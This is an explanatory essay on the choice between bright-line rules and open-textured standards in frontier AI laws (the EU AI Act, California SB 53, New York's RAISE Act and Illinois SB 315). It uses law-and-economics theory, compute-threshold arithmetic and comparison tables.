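# Bright-line rules and open-textured standards in frontier AI law

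## Rules, standards and the parts of a frontier AI law

A frontier AI law places duties on the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models, to prevent disasters such as a large cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon. The European Union has one in a chapter of its AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025, but the US Congress has not.

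The drafter of a frontier AI law must choose, term by term, how much to settle in the text. The drafter can write a number, such as a threshold that covers any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or write "reasonable care" and leave courts, regulators or companies to work out what that requires. Lawyers call a provision a rule, or a bright-line rule, when its drafter fixes the content before people act, so that applying it takes only a finding of fact. They call it a standard, or an open-textured standard, when the drafter uses general words and someone else decides what they mean when applying them to a case. Frontier AI laws mix the two, sometimes within a single sentence.

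### A speed limit and a reasonable speed

A sign that limits drivers to 55 miles per hour states a rule. The highway authority decided in advance what the law permits, so a police officer only has to measure the car's speed. A law that tells people to "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. The officer, and later perhaps a judge, must also decide whether the speed was reasonable given the rain, the traffic and the bend in the road. A rule therefore gets its content ex ante, before the conduct, while a standard gets much of its content ex post, after it. Which costs society less depends largely on how often the same situation comes up.

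A speed limit of 55 uses speed as a proxy for danger, which is harder to measure. The limit is over-inclusive because it prohibits some safe driving, such as doing 65 on an empty, dry, straight road. It is also under-inclusive because it permits some dangerous driving, such as doing 50 in fog on black ice. Lowering the limit to 45 would cover the driver on the ice, but it would also prohibit a lot more driving that does no harm.

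In theory, a "reasonable speed" standard neither penalizes safe driving nor permits dangerous driving, because it can adapt to the road and the time of day. In practice, officers and judges make both errors, and a driver may learn only in court whether his speed was legal.

### Open texture

The phrase "open texture" comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who used it in his paper "Verifiability" (1945) for a feature of almost all words that describe the world. One of his examples was the word "cat", which people use without trouble. If a creature looked in every way like a cat but then grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, the definition of "cat" would not settle whether it was one, because nobody had such a creature in mind when learning the word. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because speakers already disagree about it, and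 a sharper definition would fix that. Open texture is the possibility of vagueness, which no definition can remove because no one can list every case that might turn up.

H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He gave the example of a ban on vehicles in a public park, which plainly covers a bus or a motor car but may or may not cover an electric toy car. Hart argued that legislators cannot remove all such doubts because they cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not fully settled their own aim. A council that wanted a quiet park, for instance, has never had to decide how much quiet it would give up for children with toys. He thought a legislature can sensibly fix the outcome in advance in some fields, but in others does better to state a general aim and leave the detail to an administrative body or, as with "due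 care" in the law of negligence, to the courts.

Rules and standards are both open-textured to some degree, but the drafter of a standard leaves questions open on purpose.

Vagueness is also different from complexity. A speed code with forty limits, one for each combination of road width, vehicle weight and weather, is complicated but still a rule, while the two-word instruction "Drive reasonably" is a standard. SB 1047, a California AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. It would also have covered a model if a developer made it by fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the figures for operations. A company would have needed an engineer and an accountant to apply this test,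 but it would not have had to judge whether the model was dangerous. The EU's test for the same purpose is the three-word phrase "high impact capabilities", and two competent engineers could disagree about whether a model has them.

### Frontier models and training compute

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Loosely, a frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. The three state laws define the term exactly, as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Compute is a proxy here, as speed is on the road. Legislators like it because developers can measure it and can estimate it before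 training begins, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains.

Applying even this number requires judgment. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the computing power used in the original training run together with that used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications", so someone has to decide which modifications are material. The definition also does not settle whether, if a company uses an old model to write training data for a new one, the computing power used to write that data counts towards the new model's total.

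### The parts of the law

A frontier AI law has to settle who it covers, what they must do, who writes the detail, how the terms change as the technology does, how a court or regulator judges a breach, and when the state may stop a model. A drafter can use a rule for one of these parts and a standard for another.

Coverage under the state laws depends mostly on numerical thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties. The California legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose "significant catastrophic risk", and that the state may then need another law.

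In the EU, by contrast, a standard determines which models are covered, and a number serves as a shortcut to it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a page that carries the AI Act's text as of July 27, 2026, a general-purpose model belongs to the regulated class, models "with systemic risk", if it has high impact capabilities. The Act's preamble, in the copy that the law firm Mishcon de Reya publishes as *Recital 111*, explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the test moves whenever the best models improve. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations passes the test. This presumption is rebuttable. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest it by demonstrating from the model's capabilities that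 it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the number. Its criteria, in the Act's Annex XIII, are mostly open-ended, but Mishcon de Reya's copy includes one more presumption, that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union has a high impact on the market.

SB 53 states its duties mostly in open-textured terms. A large frontier developer must publish, and comply with, a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including testing for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards and securing model weights. The statute sets no level of risk that a model must stay under. Its definition of catastrophic risk, the law's central concept, combines a bright-line rule with a standard. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute, through one of three listed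 kinds of conduct, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The figures set how severe the incident must be, but the only guide to how likely it must be is the phrase "foreseeable and material", so a company that puts the chance at one in ten thousand cannot tell from the text whether the risk qualifies.

The EU duty demands more and is just as open-textured. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models with protocols "reflecting the state of the art" and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks".

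Deadlines are more exact, at least in the United States. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control of a model. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three states cut the time to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The 72-hour deadline still depends on a judgement, because the period can start when the developer learns enough for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The EU's equivalent deadline is "without undue delay".

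Who writes the detail matters most where a law's wording is open, and the laws assign that job differently. In California the company writes the detail in its own framework and must explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". New York starts from the same model and adds a regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill as first passed imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments made in response largely follow the Californian text, which is also full of open wording, so the added specificity will have to come largely from rules that the amendments empower an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to write. Illinois relies instead on annual independent auditors, who must follow "generally accepted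 auditing standards and best practices". Mondaq, which carries law firms' commentary, describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind. In the EU, providers can follow an approved code of practice or a harmonised technical standard, and those who do neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission under *Article 55*.

All four laws provide for revision, but only the EU lets a regulator change the main numerical threshold. The Commission must amend its thresholds when technical developments make that necessary, and the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the 10^25 figure as under review. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. SB 53 lists three qualities of a good rule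 as separate factors for the department to weigh: whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether an outsider can verify the result.

A breach in the three states leads to a civil action by the attorney general. Penalties are capped at a fixed amount, and the amount within the cap depends on the "severity" of the violation. One of the breaches is a large developer's failure to comply with its own framework. The state may therefore enforce a rule if the company wrote numerical triggers into its framework, or a standard if it promised "appropriate safeguards". The laws also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but excuse a statement made in good faith that was "reasonable under the circumstances".

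The states have retreated on the power to stop a model. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison that runs to June 2026, finds no such provision in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. New York and Illinois forbid a large frontier developer to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The EU has a broader power under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where it considers that necessary and appropriate.

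### The four laws compared

Two of the four laws, New York's and Illinois's, have yet to take effect. Under *Article 55*, the EU's duties for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2, 2025, and SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table follows the amended version in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) was enacted on July 6, 2026.

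| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | Duties apply since August 2, 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who is covered | Open: "high impact capabilities". Numeric: presumption above 10^25 operations | Numeric: more than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Numeric: same figures as California | Numeric: same figures as California |
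| What they must do | Open: state-of-the-art evaluation; mitigation of systemic risk; reports "without undue delay" | Open: content of the framework. Numeric: incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Open: content of the framework. Numeric: reports in 72 hours, or 24 | Open: content of the framework. Numeric: reports in 72 hours, or 24; one audit a year |
| Who writes the detail | Open: codes of practice, harmonised standards or "alternative adequate means" | Open: the developer | Open: the developer, plus rules from a state office | Open: the developer, checked by auditors under "generally accepted" standards |
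| How the terms change | Open: Commission amends thresholds "when necessary" | Numeric: yearly recommendations, first due by January 1, 2027; legislature decides | Numeric: yearly report from January 1, 2028; legislature decides | Numeric: yearly report from January 1, 2029; legislature decides |
| How breaches are judged | Open: Commission assesses whether a provider's means are adequate | Numeric: cap of $1 million per violation. Open: "severity" | Numeric: cap of $1 million, then $3 million. Open: "severity" |
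| When the state may stop a model | Open: Commission may request restriction, withdrawal or recall | No such power in the Act | No risk-based power; filing required, $1,000 a day for failure | No risk-based power; filing required, $1,000 a day for failure |

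## The economics of deciding in advance or afterwards

Working out what a law requires costs money. A legislature can do that work once by writing a rule, or it can write a standard and leave companies, regulators and courts to do the work each time a question comes up. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Ehrlich and Posner argued that lawmakers decide how precisely to write laws largely to keep these costs down. Later papers identified which costs matter most in different fields.

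### Three ways to retire a pilot

From 1959, US aviation regulations barred anyone aged 60 or over from piloting a commercial airliner. Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, used this rule as his example. He supposed that the regulator wanted pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeded the cost of finding and training replacements. He then wrote the law in three ways: as the age limit, as a ban on any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident", and as a set of tables that disqualified pilots according to combinations of age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

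Diver judged these versions by three qualities. A law is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone concerned accepts, accessible if people can apply it without too much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the lawmaker wanted. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many pilots who could still fly safely. "Unreasonable risk" looks congruent, but two officials may read it differently. The tables are objective and may sort pilots accurately, but they take a lot of work to apply.

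Fixing one fault in a rule tends to introduce another. An exception for healthy sixty-year-olds needs a definition of "healthy". "Reasonably healthy" is vague. "Able to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes" is clear but has little to do with flying, and anything more accurate would need the tables again. A drafter can also start from "unreasonable risk" and add a list of factors to consider, such as age and alertness, but Diver thought such lists make a law little clearer unless they give the weights. Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists factors such as the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users, but gives no weights.

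Diver also warned against judging a law by its wording alone. If everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "over 60", the vague version would be as transparent as the age limit. He suggested giving hypothetical cases to a sample of the people a law covers, then measuring how far they agree with each other and with the lawmaker, and how long they take. A state could try this on SB 53 by asking safety engineers at several companies which of ten described models pose a "foreseeable and material" risk of catastrophe. Diver thought such measures would be expensive and only rough proxies, but the sample for SB 53 would be small because the law covers so few companies.

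To compare the versions, Diver adapted a list of costs from Ehrlich and Posner: the costs of people breaking or evading the law, of covering the wrong cases, of writing the law and of applying it. Clear wording usually improves compliance and makes disputes rarer and easier to settle, but it usually costs more to write because the drafters have to gather information and agree on where to draw the line. Its effect on coverage is uncertain, because it may only replace mistakes in applying a vague rule with mistakes about cases the drafters failed to foresee.

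The most important of these costs varies by field. An agency with a crowded docket applies its law over and over, so it gains most from clear wording. Diver compared how four federal agencies set fines and found that the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which had the most cases, also had the clearest penalty standard. He favoured clear rules for conduct that is easy to hide, such as overfishing, because such rules are easier to enforce and give offenders less reason to spend money on evasion. Training and internal testing of AI models happen out of public view, so this argument applies to them too.

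Diver's account also fits the use of "severity" to set fines in state AI laws. He expected penalty provisions to be vague because few officials apply them, and only after finding a breach, and because the right fine depends on how much the offender gained and how likely the state was to catch the offender. He also expected bodies with many members to favour open words, since members who cannot agree on a number may still agree on "unreasonable risk". Legislators may therefore have chosen "foreseeable and material" in SB 53 as much because it was hard to get a majority to agree on a specific probability as because they thought the phrase would work better.

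### Kaplow's inequality

Most later writers on the economics of rules and standards start from Kaplow's (1992) *Rules Versus Standards*. Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, distinguished the two only by whether the law's content is set before or after people act. He compared the costs of writing a law, learning what it requires and applying it to past conduct. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards usually cost more to learn and apply. People are also more likely to obey a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires.

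A legislature does the work of writing a law once, but companies and courts have to learn and apply it again and again, so whether to settle the details in advance depends on how often the law is used. Detailed rules make sense for the tax due on a salary, because millions of people need the answer every year, but much less sense for a situation that may arise once in a decade, or never.

Let F be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard. Let n be the number of decisions the law governs in a year, and s the amount that having a rule saves on each decision. A rule is worth writing if

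n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + n₃s₃ + … > F

where the numbers mark the years in which the rule is in force. The saving s includes what the company no longer spends on advice, what the state and the company no longer spend on disputes, and the harm that better compliance prevents. From this one subtracts the harm that the rule does by fitting some cases badly.

Suppose that writing a detailed rule on how to test models for some dangerous capability costs $10 million more than writing "test appropriately". The law governs 40 decisions a year, and on each one the rule saves a company $0.25 million in technical and legal advice. One decision in ten leads to a dispute, and the rule makes each dispute $0.5 million cheaper, or $0.05 million per decision. In its first year the rule also does $0.1 million of harm per decision, because the tests suit some models badly, so the net saving is $0.2 million per decision.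 As models change, this harm grows by $0.1 million per decision each year.

| Year | Saving per decision | Saving that year (40 decisions) | Running total after the $10 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.2 million | $8 million | −$2 million |
| 2 | $0.1 million | $4 million | +$2 million |
| 3 | $0 | $0 | +$2 million |
| 4 | −$0.1 million | −$4 million | −$2 million |

The rule recovers its cost during the second year and is worthless in the third. If it remains in force for a fourth year, companies have to run tests that no longer suit their models, and the legislature would have done better to write the standard.

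The inequality leaves out how complicated the law is. Kaplow treated that as a separate question, and his encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) covers the precision of the law in one part and rules and standards in another. A fairer comparison of rules and standards sets a simple rule against an equally simple standard, or a detailed rule against a detailed inquiry in court. Critics who conclude that rules are crude have often compared a simple rule, such as an age limit, with a standard under which the judge considers everything. Diver's tables are a rule, and they cover more facts about a pilot than a tired official applying "unreasonable risk" might consider.

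### Few companies, but not always few decisions

Few companies are large frontier developers under the state laws. If there are six, and each assesses four new models a year for catastrophic risk, the duty to assess governs 24 decisions a year. With 24 decisions instead of 40, the rule in the example saves $4.8 million in its first year and $2.4 million in its second, and never repays its cost. The models also differ from one another, so a rule that covered them all properly would need many branches and a larger F. Kaplow's variable therefore favours a standard for the central duty of a frontier AI law.

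Economic reasoning favours a rule for deciding who the law covers. Every company that trains a large model needs to know whether it is a frontier developer, including the many that turn out not to be, and so do investors and lawyers. A compute threshold is also easy to write, at least for a state that borrows one, as New York and Illinois borrowed California's. The same reasoning favours a numerical deadline for incident reports. "72 hours" is no harder to draft than "without undue delay", and it spares a company an argument about the meaning of "undue" during an emergency.

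Whether a rule is worth writing depends on the number of similar decisions under each provision, which can be large even when there are few companies. If developers had to decide after every round of fine-tuning whether the new version needed a fresh risk assessment, six companies might face that question hundreds of times a year, and a rule defining "new version" could repay its cost within months.

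Courts can also make a standard more like a rule over time, because later courts may follow earlier decisions about what it requires. Taxpayers and drivers produce enough cases for this to happen quickly. Six AI companies may produce only one reported judgment in several years, and settlements with the attorney general produce none, so the cost of learning what the standard requires may stay high for a long time. Proposals to begin with principles and add rules later therefore need a source of experience other than litigation.

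### Fast change

The faster the technology changes, the less time a rule has to recover its cost. If the saving in the example fell by $0.05 million a year instead of $0.1 million, the rule would save $8 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million in successive years, which adds up to twice its cost. If the saving fell by $0.2 million a year, the rule would save $8 million in its first year and nothing in its second, and would never recover its cost.

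Lawmakers can amend a rule, but doing so takes work, and the old rule does harm until they finish, which can take decades. The Federal Aviation Administration adopted an age limit for pilots in 1959, and Congress did not raise it to 65 until 2007.

A standard also lets whoever applies it use knowledge that the drafters lacked. A legislature may have to act when it knows only that a practice is probably dangerous. A regulator or court reviewing the practice two years later may know that it is dangerous in some models and harmless in others, and can decide accordingly. If the statute instead prescribed a particular test, companies would have to keep running it after researchers found a better one.

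Fast change also makes a standard more expensive to follow. Under the EU's duty to evaluate models with protocols "reflecting the state of the art", a provider has to keep finding out what the state of the art is, and may need new advice for each model. Fast change therefore favours a standard only when the extra cost of keeping up with it is smaller than the harm from an outdated rule. That is probably true for tests of dangerous capabilities, where the methods are new, but much less likely for incident reporting or record keeping, since a 72-hour deadline does not become less sensible when models improve.

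### Who has the expertise

A rule lets the state investigate a question once for everybody, while under a standard each company has to investigate for itself. If a study of which safeguards stop people from extracting instructions for a biological weapon costs $5 million, six companies that each run it spend $30 million, and five of the six studies are largely wasted. In Kaplow's terms, costly expertise is therefore a reason to write a rule.

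The argument depends on the state being able to do the study as well as a company. In frontier AI, the companies have the models before anyone else, along with the usage logs and most of the people who know how to test them. A rule from an ill-informed agency would cost little to apply but might protect nobody. A standard leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies, which understand them best.

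Those same companies have an interest in the answer. Kaplow's framework assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs, but a developer may be the only one who does. Under "reasonable care" it can claim that a safeguard would be ruinously expensive or make the model far less useful, and a regulator may be unable to check. A rule leaves less room for such claims, because the company must comply whatever it says about cost. The companies' greater expertise is therefore a reason for open wording only where an outsider can check what they say, as Illinois intends its auditors to do. Otherwise, the state may do better with a somewhat crude but enforceable rule.

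### Vague standards and the choice of how careful to be

John Calfee and Richard Craswell showed in "Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards" (1984) that a vague law can make people take too much care or too little. Craswell and Calfee worked out the mathematics in "Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards" (1986).

Suppose a company spends an amount x on care, and H(x) is the expected harm at that level of care. Society is best off when x + H(x) is as small as possible. The company pays for the harm only if a court finds that it took too little care. If the chance of this is p(x), the company will try to minimize x + p(x)H(x). Spending more on care reduces the expected harm, but the company counts only the share it expects to pay for. Spending more also reduces the chance of losing in court, which benefits the company without any further benefit to society. The company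 takes too much care if this courtroom effect is strong enough, and too little if it is weak.

The table gives invented figures in millions of dollars. Society does best if the company spends $10 million, which is also the standard courts aim for.

| Spending on care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Company's cost if it knows where the court draws the line | Company's cost if courts are fairly predictable | Company's cost if courts are very unpredictable |
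|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 38 (95% chance of losing) | 22 (55%) |
| 10 | 26 | 36 | 10 | 23 (50%) | 23 (50%) |
| 20 | 18 | 38 | 20 | 20.9 (5%) | 28.1 (45%) |

A company that knows where the line is spends exactly $10 million. If courts are fairly predictable, the company spends $20 million, which is more than society needs, because doing so almost guarantees that it wins. If courts are very unpredictable, extra care hardly improves its chances, so it does best to spend nothing. These two cases differ only in the spread of possible judgements, since the wording of the law and the average judgement of the courts are the same in both.

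Open wording in frontier AI law could therefore delay useful models or let dangerous ones through, depending on how well companies can guess what a court will decide. Guidance that narrows the range of guesses helps in the last column of the table, but companies may remain overcautious until the line is almost certain. A safe harbour, a list of steps that always suffice, would remove the remaining doubt for any company that followed it.

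The model assumes that a losing company pays for all the harm, but the state AI laws cap their fines. If SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million replaced damages in the example, the company would spend nothing on care under any of the three kinds of court, since no amount of care could save it more than $1 million. Private lawsuits and the company's reputation still give it reasons to be careful. But clearer wording would do little to change the effect of the fines unless the legislature also raised them.

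### Harm too large to pay for

"Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compares two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Under liability, a company pays damages after it causes harm, whereas under regulation the state requires precautions beforehand. When Posner returned to the subject as a federal appeals judge, he singled out Shavell's paper among the work he built on.

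Shavell identified four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. Companies often know more than regulators about their risks and the cost of reducing them, which favours liability because it lets them choose their own precautions. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts have work only when something goes wrong. But a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, or may escape a lawsuit altogether, for instance because victims cannot prove who was responsible. Both possibilities favour regulation. Shavell concluded that sensible policy often combines liability and regulation.

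A company's limited ability to pay can greatly weaken the incentive that liability gives it to prevent harm. In a hypothetical example, a company worth $2 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve the risk. The safeguard would save society an expected $500 million a year but save the company only $10 million, because its owners can lose no more than $2 billion. Liability would therefore not give the company enough reason to buy the safeguard, even if courts never made mistakes. Insurance could change this if the insurer priced the risk correctly and covered the full amount, but few insurers would offer $100 billion of cover.

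Under SB 53's thresholds, the smallest company subject to the law's heavier duties could cause property damage that barely counts as a catastrophe and still face a claim for twice its yearly revenue. A pandemic started with a model's help would cost far more, and victims would struggle to prove which model the attacker used.

Shavell's reasoning is a strong argument for acting early to control the worst risks of AI instead of relying on damages alone. It is a weaker argument for rules, because regulation and liability can each use either rules or standards. An inspector can apply a standard such as "adequate safeguards" before a model is released, and a court can award damages afterwards because a company broke a rule such as a numerical limit.

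The possibility of irreversible harm is a reason to settle some requirements in advance, even imperfectly. A standard improves as decisions accumulate, because companies learn from each dispute what the words require. If the first dispute concerns a disaster, they learn only after people have died. But severe harm also makes it worse for a law to miss a dangerous model, and Diver favoured flexible or intricate formulas where such mistakes do great damage. He applied the same reasoning to licences, because officials make relatively few licensing decisions, and these concern large, complicated matters that a simple formula is likely to get wrong. The decision to release a frontier model is more like a licensing decision than a speed limit, so the possibility of irreversible harm favours an early decision by someone with room for judgement.

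### Objections to the economic account

Some legal scholars doubt that costs explain much about the choice between rules and standards. In *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976), the Harvard law professor Duncan Kennedy used contract law to argue that disputes about the form of law are disputes about morality and politics. He connected a preference for strict rules with individualism, the view that people may pursue their own interests within known boundaries, and a preference for standards with altruism, the view that people owe some regard to the interests of others. On this account, an estimate of F would not settle a dispute over AI law between someone who wants only a compute threshold and someone who prefers "reasonable care". The first may think that a company below the threshold owes the public no special care, while the second may think that every developer owes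 it.

Kennedy's point applies best to the duties in a frontier AI law, because people who disagree about what a developer owes the public will still disagree after an economist tells them what each version costs. It applies poorly to much of the rest of the law. For example, a person of either outlook can prefer a fixed deadline for incident reports because it is cheaper to follow.

Pierre Schlag's "Rules and Standards" (1985) argues that the debate could go on forever, because each side has a respectable argument to match the other's. Rules tell people where the line is, which helps them obey but also lets them do harmful things that fall just short of it. Standards make people think about the harm, though they also deter harmless conduct. Kaplow's inequality partly answers Schlag by making the choice depend on the number of decisions, their cost and the period involved. But a lawmaker who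 has to guess at F, and at how fast a rule will go out of date, can adjust the guesses to support whichever form they already preferred. The figures in the examples above are also only illustrative, and different ones could change the answer.

In "Problems with Rules" (1995), Cass Sunstein accepted that a legal system needs rules but described their faults. Rules become outdated as circumstances change, and people evade them by following their wording while defeating their purpose. Rules can also hide the use of judgement, because an official who dislikes what a rule requires may quietly decline to enforce it. Kaplow's model can treat all these faults as reductions in the saving s. But hidden judgement is easy to overlook, and applying the compute threshold involves some. The engineer who decides whether a round of training was a "material modification" under SB 53 exercises discretion, and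 nobody outside the company may ever learn of it.

Frederick Schauer questioned how much the initial choice matters. In "The Convergence of Rules and Standards" (2003), he argued that people who apply a law tend to push it away from the form in which the legislature wrote it. Judges and officials find exceptions to rules that give absurd results, which makes the rules more like standards, and they invent tests and checklists to avoid applying a standard from scratch each time, which makes the standard more like a rule. If he is right, a legislature's choice of the wrong form is a smaller mistake than the economic account implies, because the people who apply the law will partly correct it.

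How quickly an open standard gains detail depends on how often people apply it. A tax office that handles thousands of similar claims will soon have a checklist. An attorney general who brings one action every few years against a frontier developer will have few cases to build one from. A legislature that writes open duties for six companies should expect them to stay vague for years unless a regulator, an auditor or the companies themselves write the detail.

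## What numeric thresholds catch and miss

Economic reasoning favours a rule for deciding who a frontier AI law covers, but a compute threshold works only as long as computing power is a good indicator of danger. The evidence on this relationship changed a good deal during 2026.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A developer can tell before training a model whether it will cross a training-compute threshold, because it reserves its chips months ahead and knows roughly how many operations the run will take. It can then have its paperwork ready by the release date. A legislature could instead cover any model able to help someone build a weapon, but the developer would then learn whether the law applied only after training and testing the model, and two testers might disagree.

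Compute also tracks performance more closely than parameter count or training data size, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, which rates it the hardest of the three to manipulate. A developer can halve a model's parameters and train it for longer with little loss of performance, but cutting the number of operations usually makes the model worse unless the developer's methods have also improved.

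A large training run is hard to hide from a government that can demand records. It needs thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in a building that draws tens of megawatts, and the company has contracts and bills for all of it. Such a run is much easier to hide from everyone else. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that most well-known commercial developers do not publish their training compute totals, so the available figures for closed models are third-party estimates.

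### Where the numbers came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, defined the models it covered in two ways. The first was a standard that covered models that performed well at tasks posing "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. The second was a rule that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it applied until the Commerce Department wrote a better one. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. Developers of models above either threshold had to report to the government.

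The order did not explain the figure of 10^26, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls it arbitrary. It was just above the largest training runs of the time, so it applied only to future models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the largest run of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25. In December 2023 the EU's negotiators settled on 10^25, which was low enough to cover models already on sale, including Gemini Ultra and, on the usual outside estimate of 2.2 × 10^25, OpenAI's GPT-4.

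President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule the Biden administration issued that month, also used 10^26, and the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. By then, the number had also appeared in California legislation.

Two versions of California's SB 1047 combined a threshold of 10^26 training operations with a second test, but to opposite effect. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered a smaller model if its developer could reasonably expect it to match what a 10^26 model could do in 2024. As training methods improved, that clause would have covered smaller and smaller models. After companies objected that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced the clause with a requirement that a model also cost more than $100 million to train. As computing became cheaper, that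 requirement would have exempted larger and larger models, and only the legislature could have changed it.

| Measure | Compute line | Second test | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological sequence data | None | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | Commission can also designate models below the line | In force |
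| SB 1047, May 2024 version | 10^26 | **Or** likely to match a 10^26 model of 2024 | Amended |
| SB 1047, final version | 10^26 | **And** training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | **And** company revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only | In force |

SB 53 moved the financial threshold from the model to the company and set it at $500 million in revenue. A company's revenue indicates whether it can afford the paperwork, but not whether its model is dangerous. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no sales could train a model as large as any of its rivals' and still have no duty to publish a frontier AI framework. It would have only the lighter duties, which National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists as a transparency report, incident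 reports and whistleblower protections.

The state laws also left out the lower threshold for biological models. Their definition requires broad training data, so a model trained only on protein sequences would probably fall outside it, whatever its size.

### Counting to 10^26

Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each of which completes 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The sum is short:

20,000 × 5 × 10^14 = 10^19 operations a second

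10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

The same chips would pass the EU's line on the twelfth day.

"Useful" matters because a chip spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips, so it does less work than its advertised speed implies. As a rough check, leaked data described in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* indicate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the training took 2.2 × 10^25 operations in total, each chip managed about 10^14 operations a second, roughly a third of its advertised speed. The chips that followed were about three times as fast, so 5 × 10^14 would be fairly high for them and easy for newer chips to reach.

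The run in the example uses about 56 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, it costs $111 million, so the compute and cost thresholds in the final SB 1047 would have nearly coincided. At $1.50 an hour, it costs $83 million, and the bill would not have covered the same model.

### What goes into the total

Laws that use the same unit can still count different things. Both SB 53 and the EU Act count later training as well as the original run, but only the EU Act, in Recital 111, mentions the computing used to generate synthetic training data.

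The omission can decide a case. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. It uses another 2 × 10^25 running an older model to write training data. The total is 9 × 10^25 without the data generation and 1.1 × 10^26 with it. Both totals exceed the European threshold, but only the second exceeds California's, so whether this is a frontier model in California depends on whether the data generation counts.

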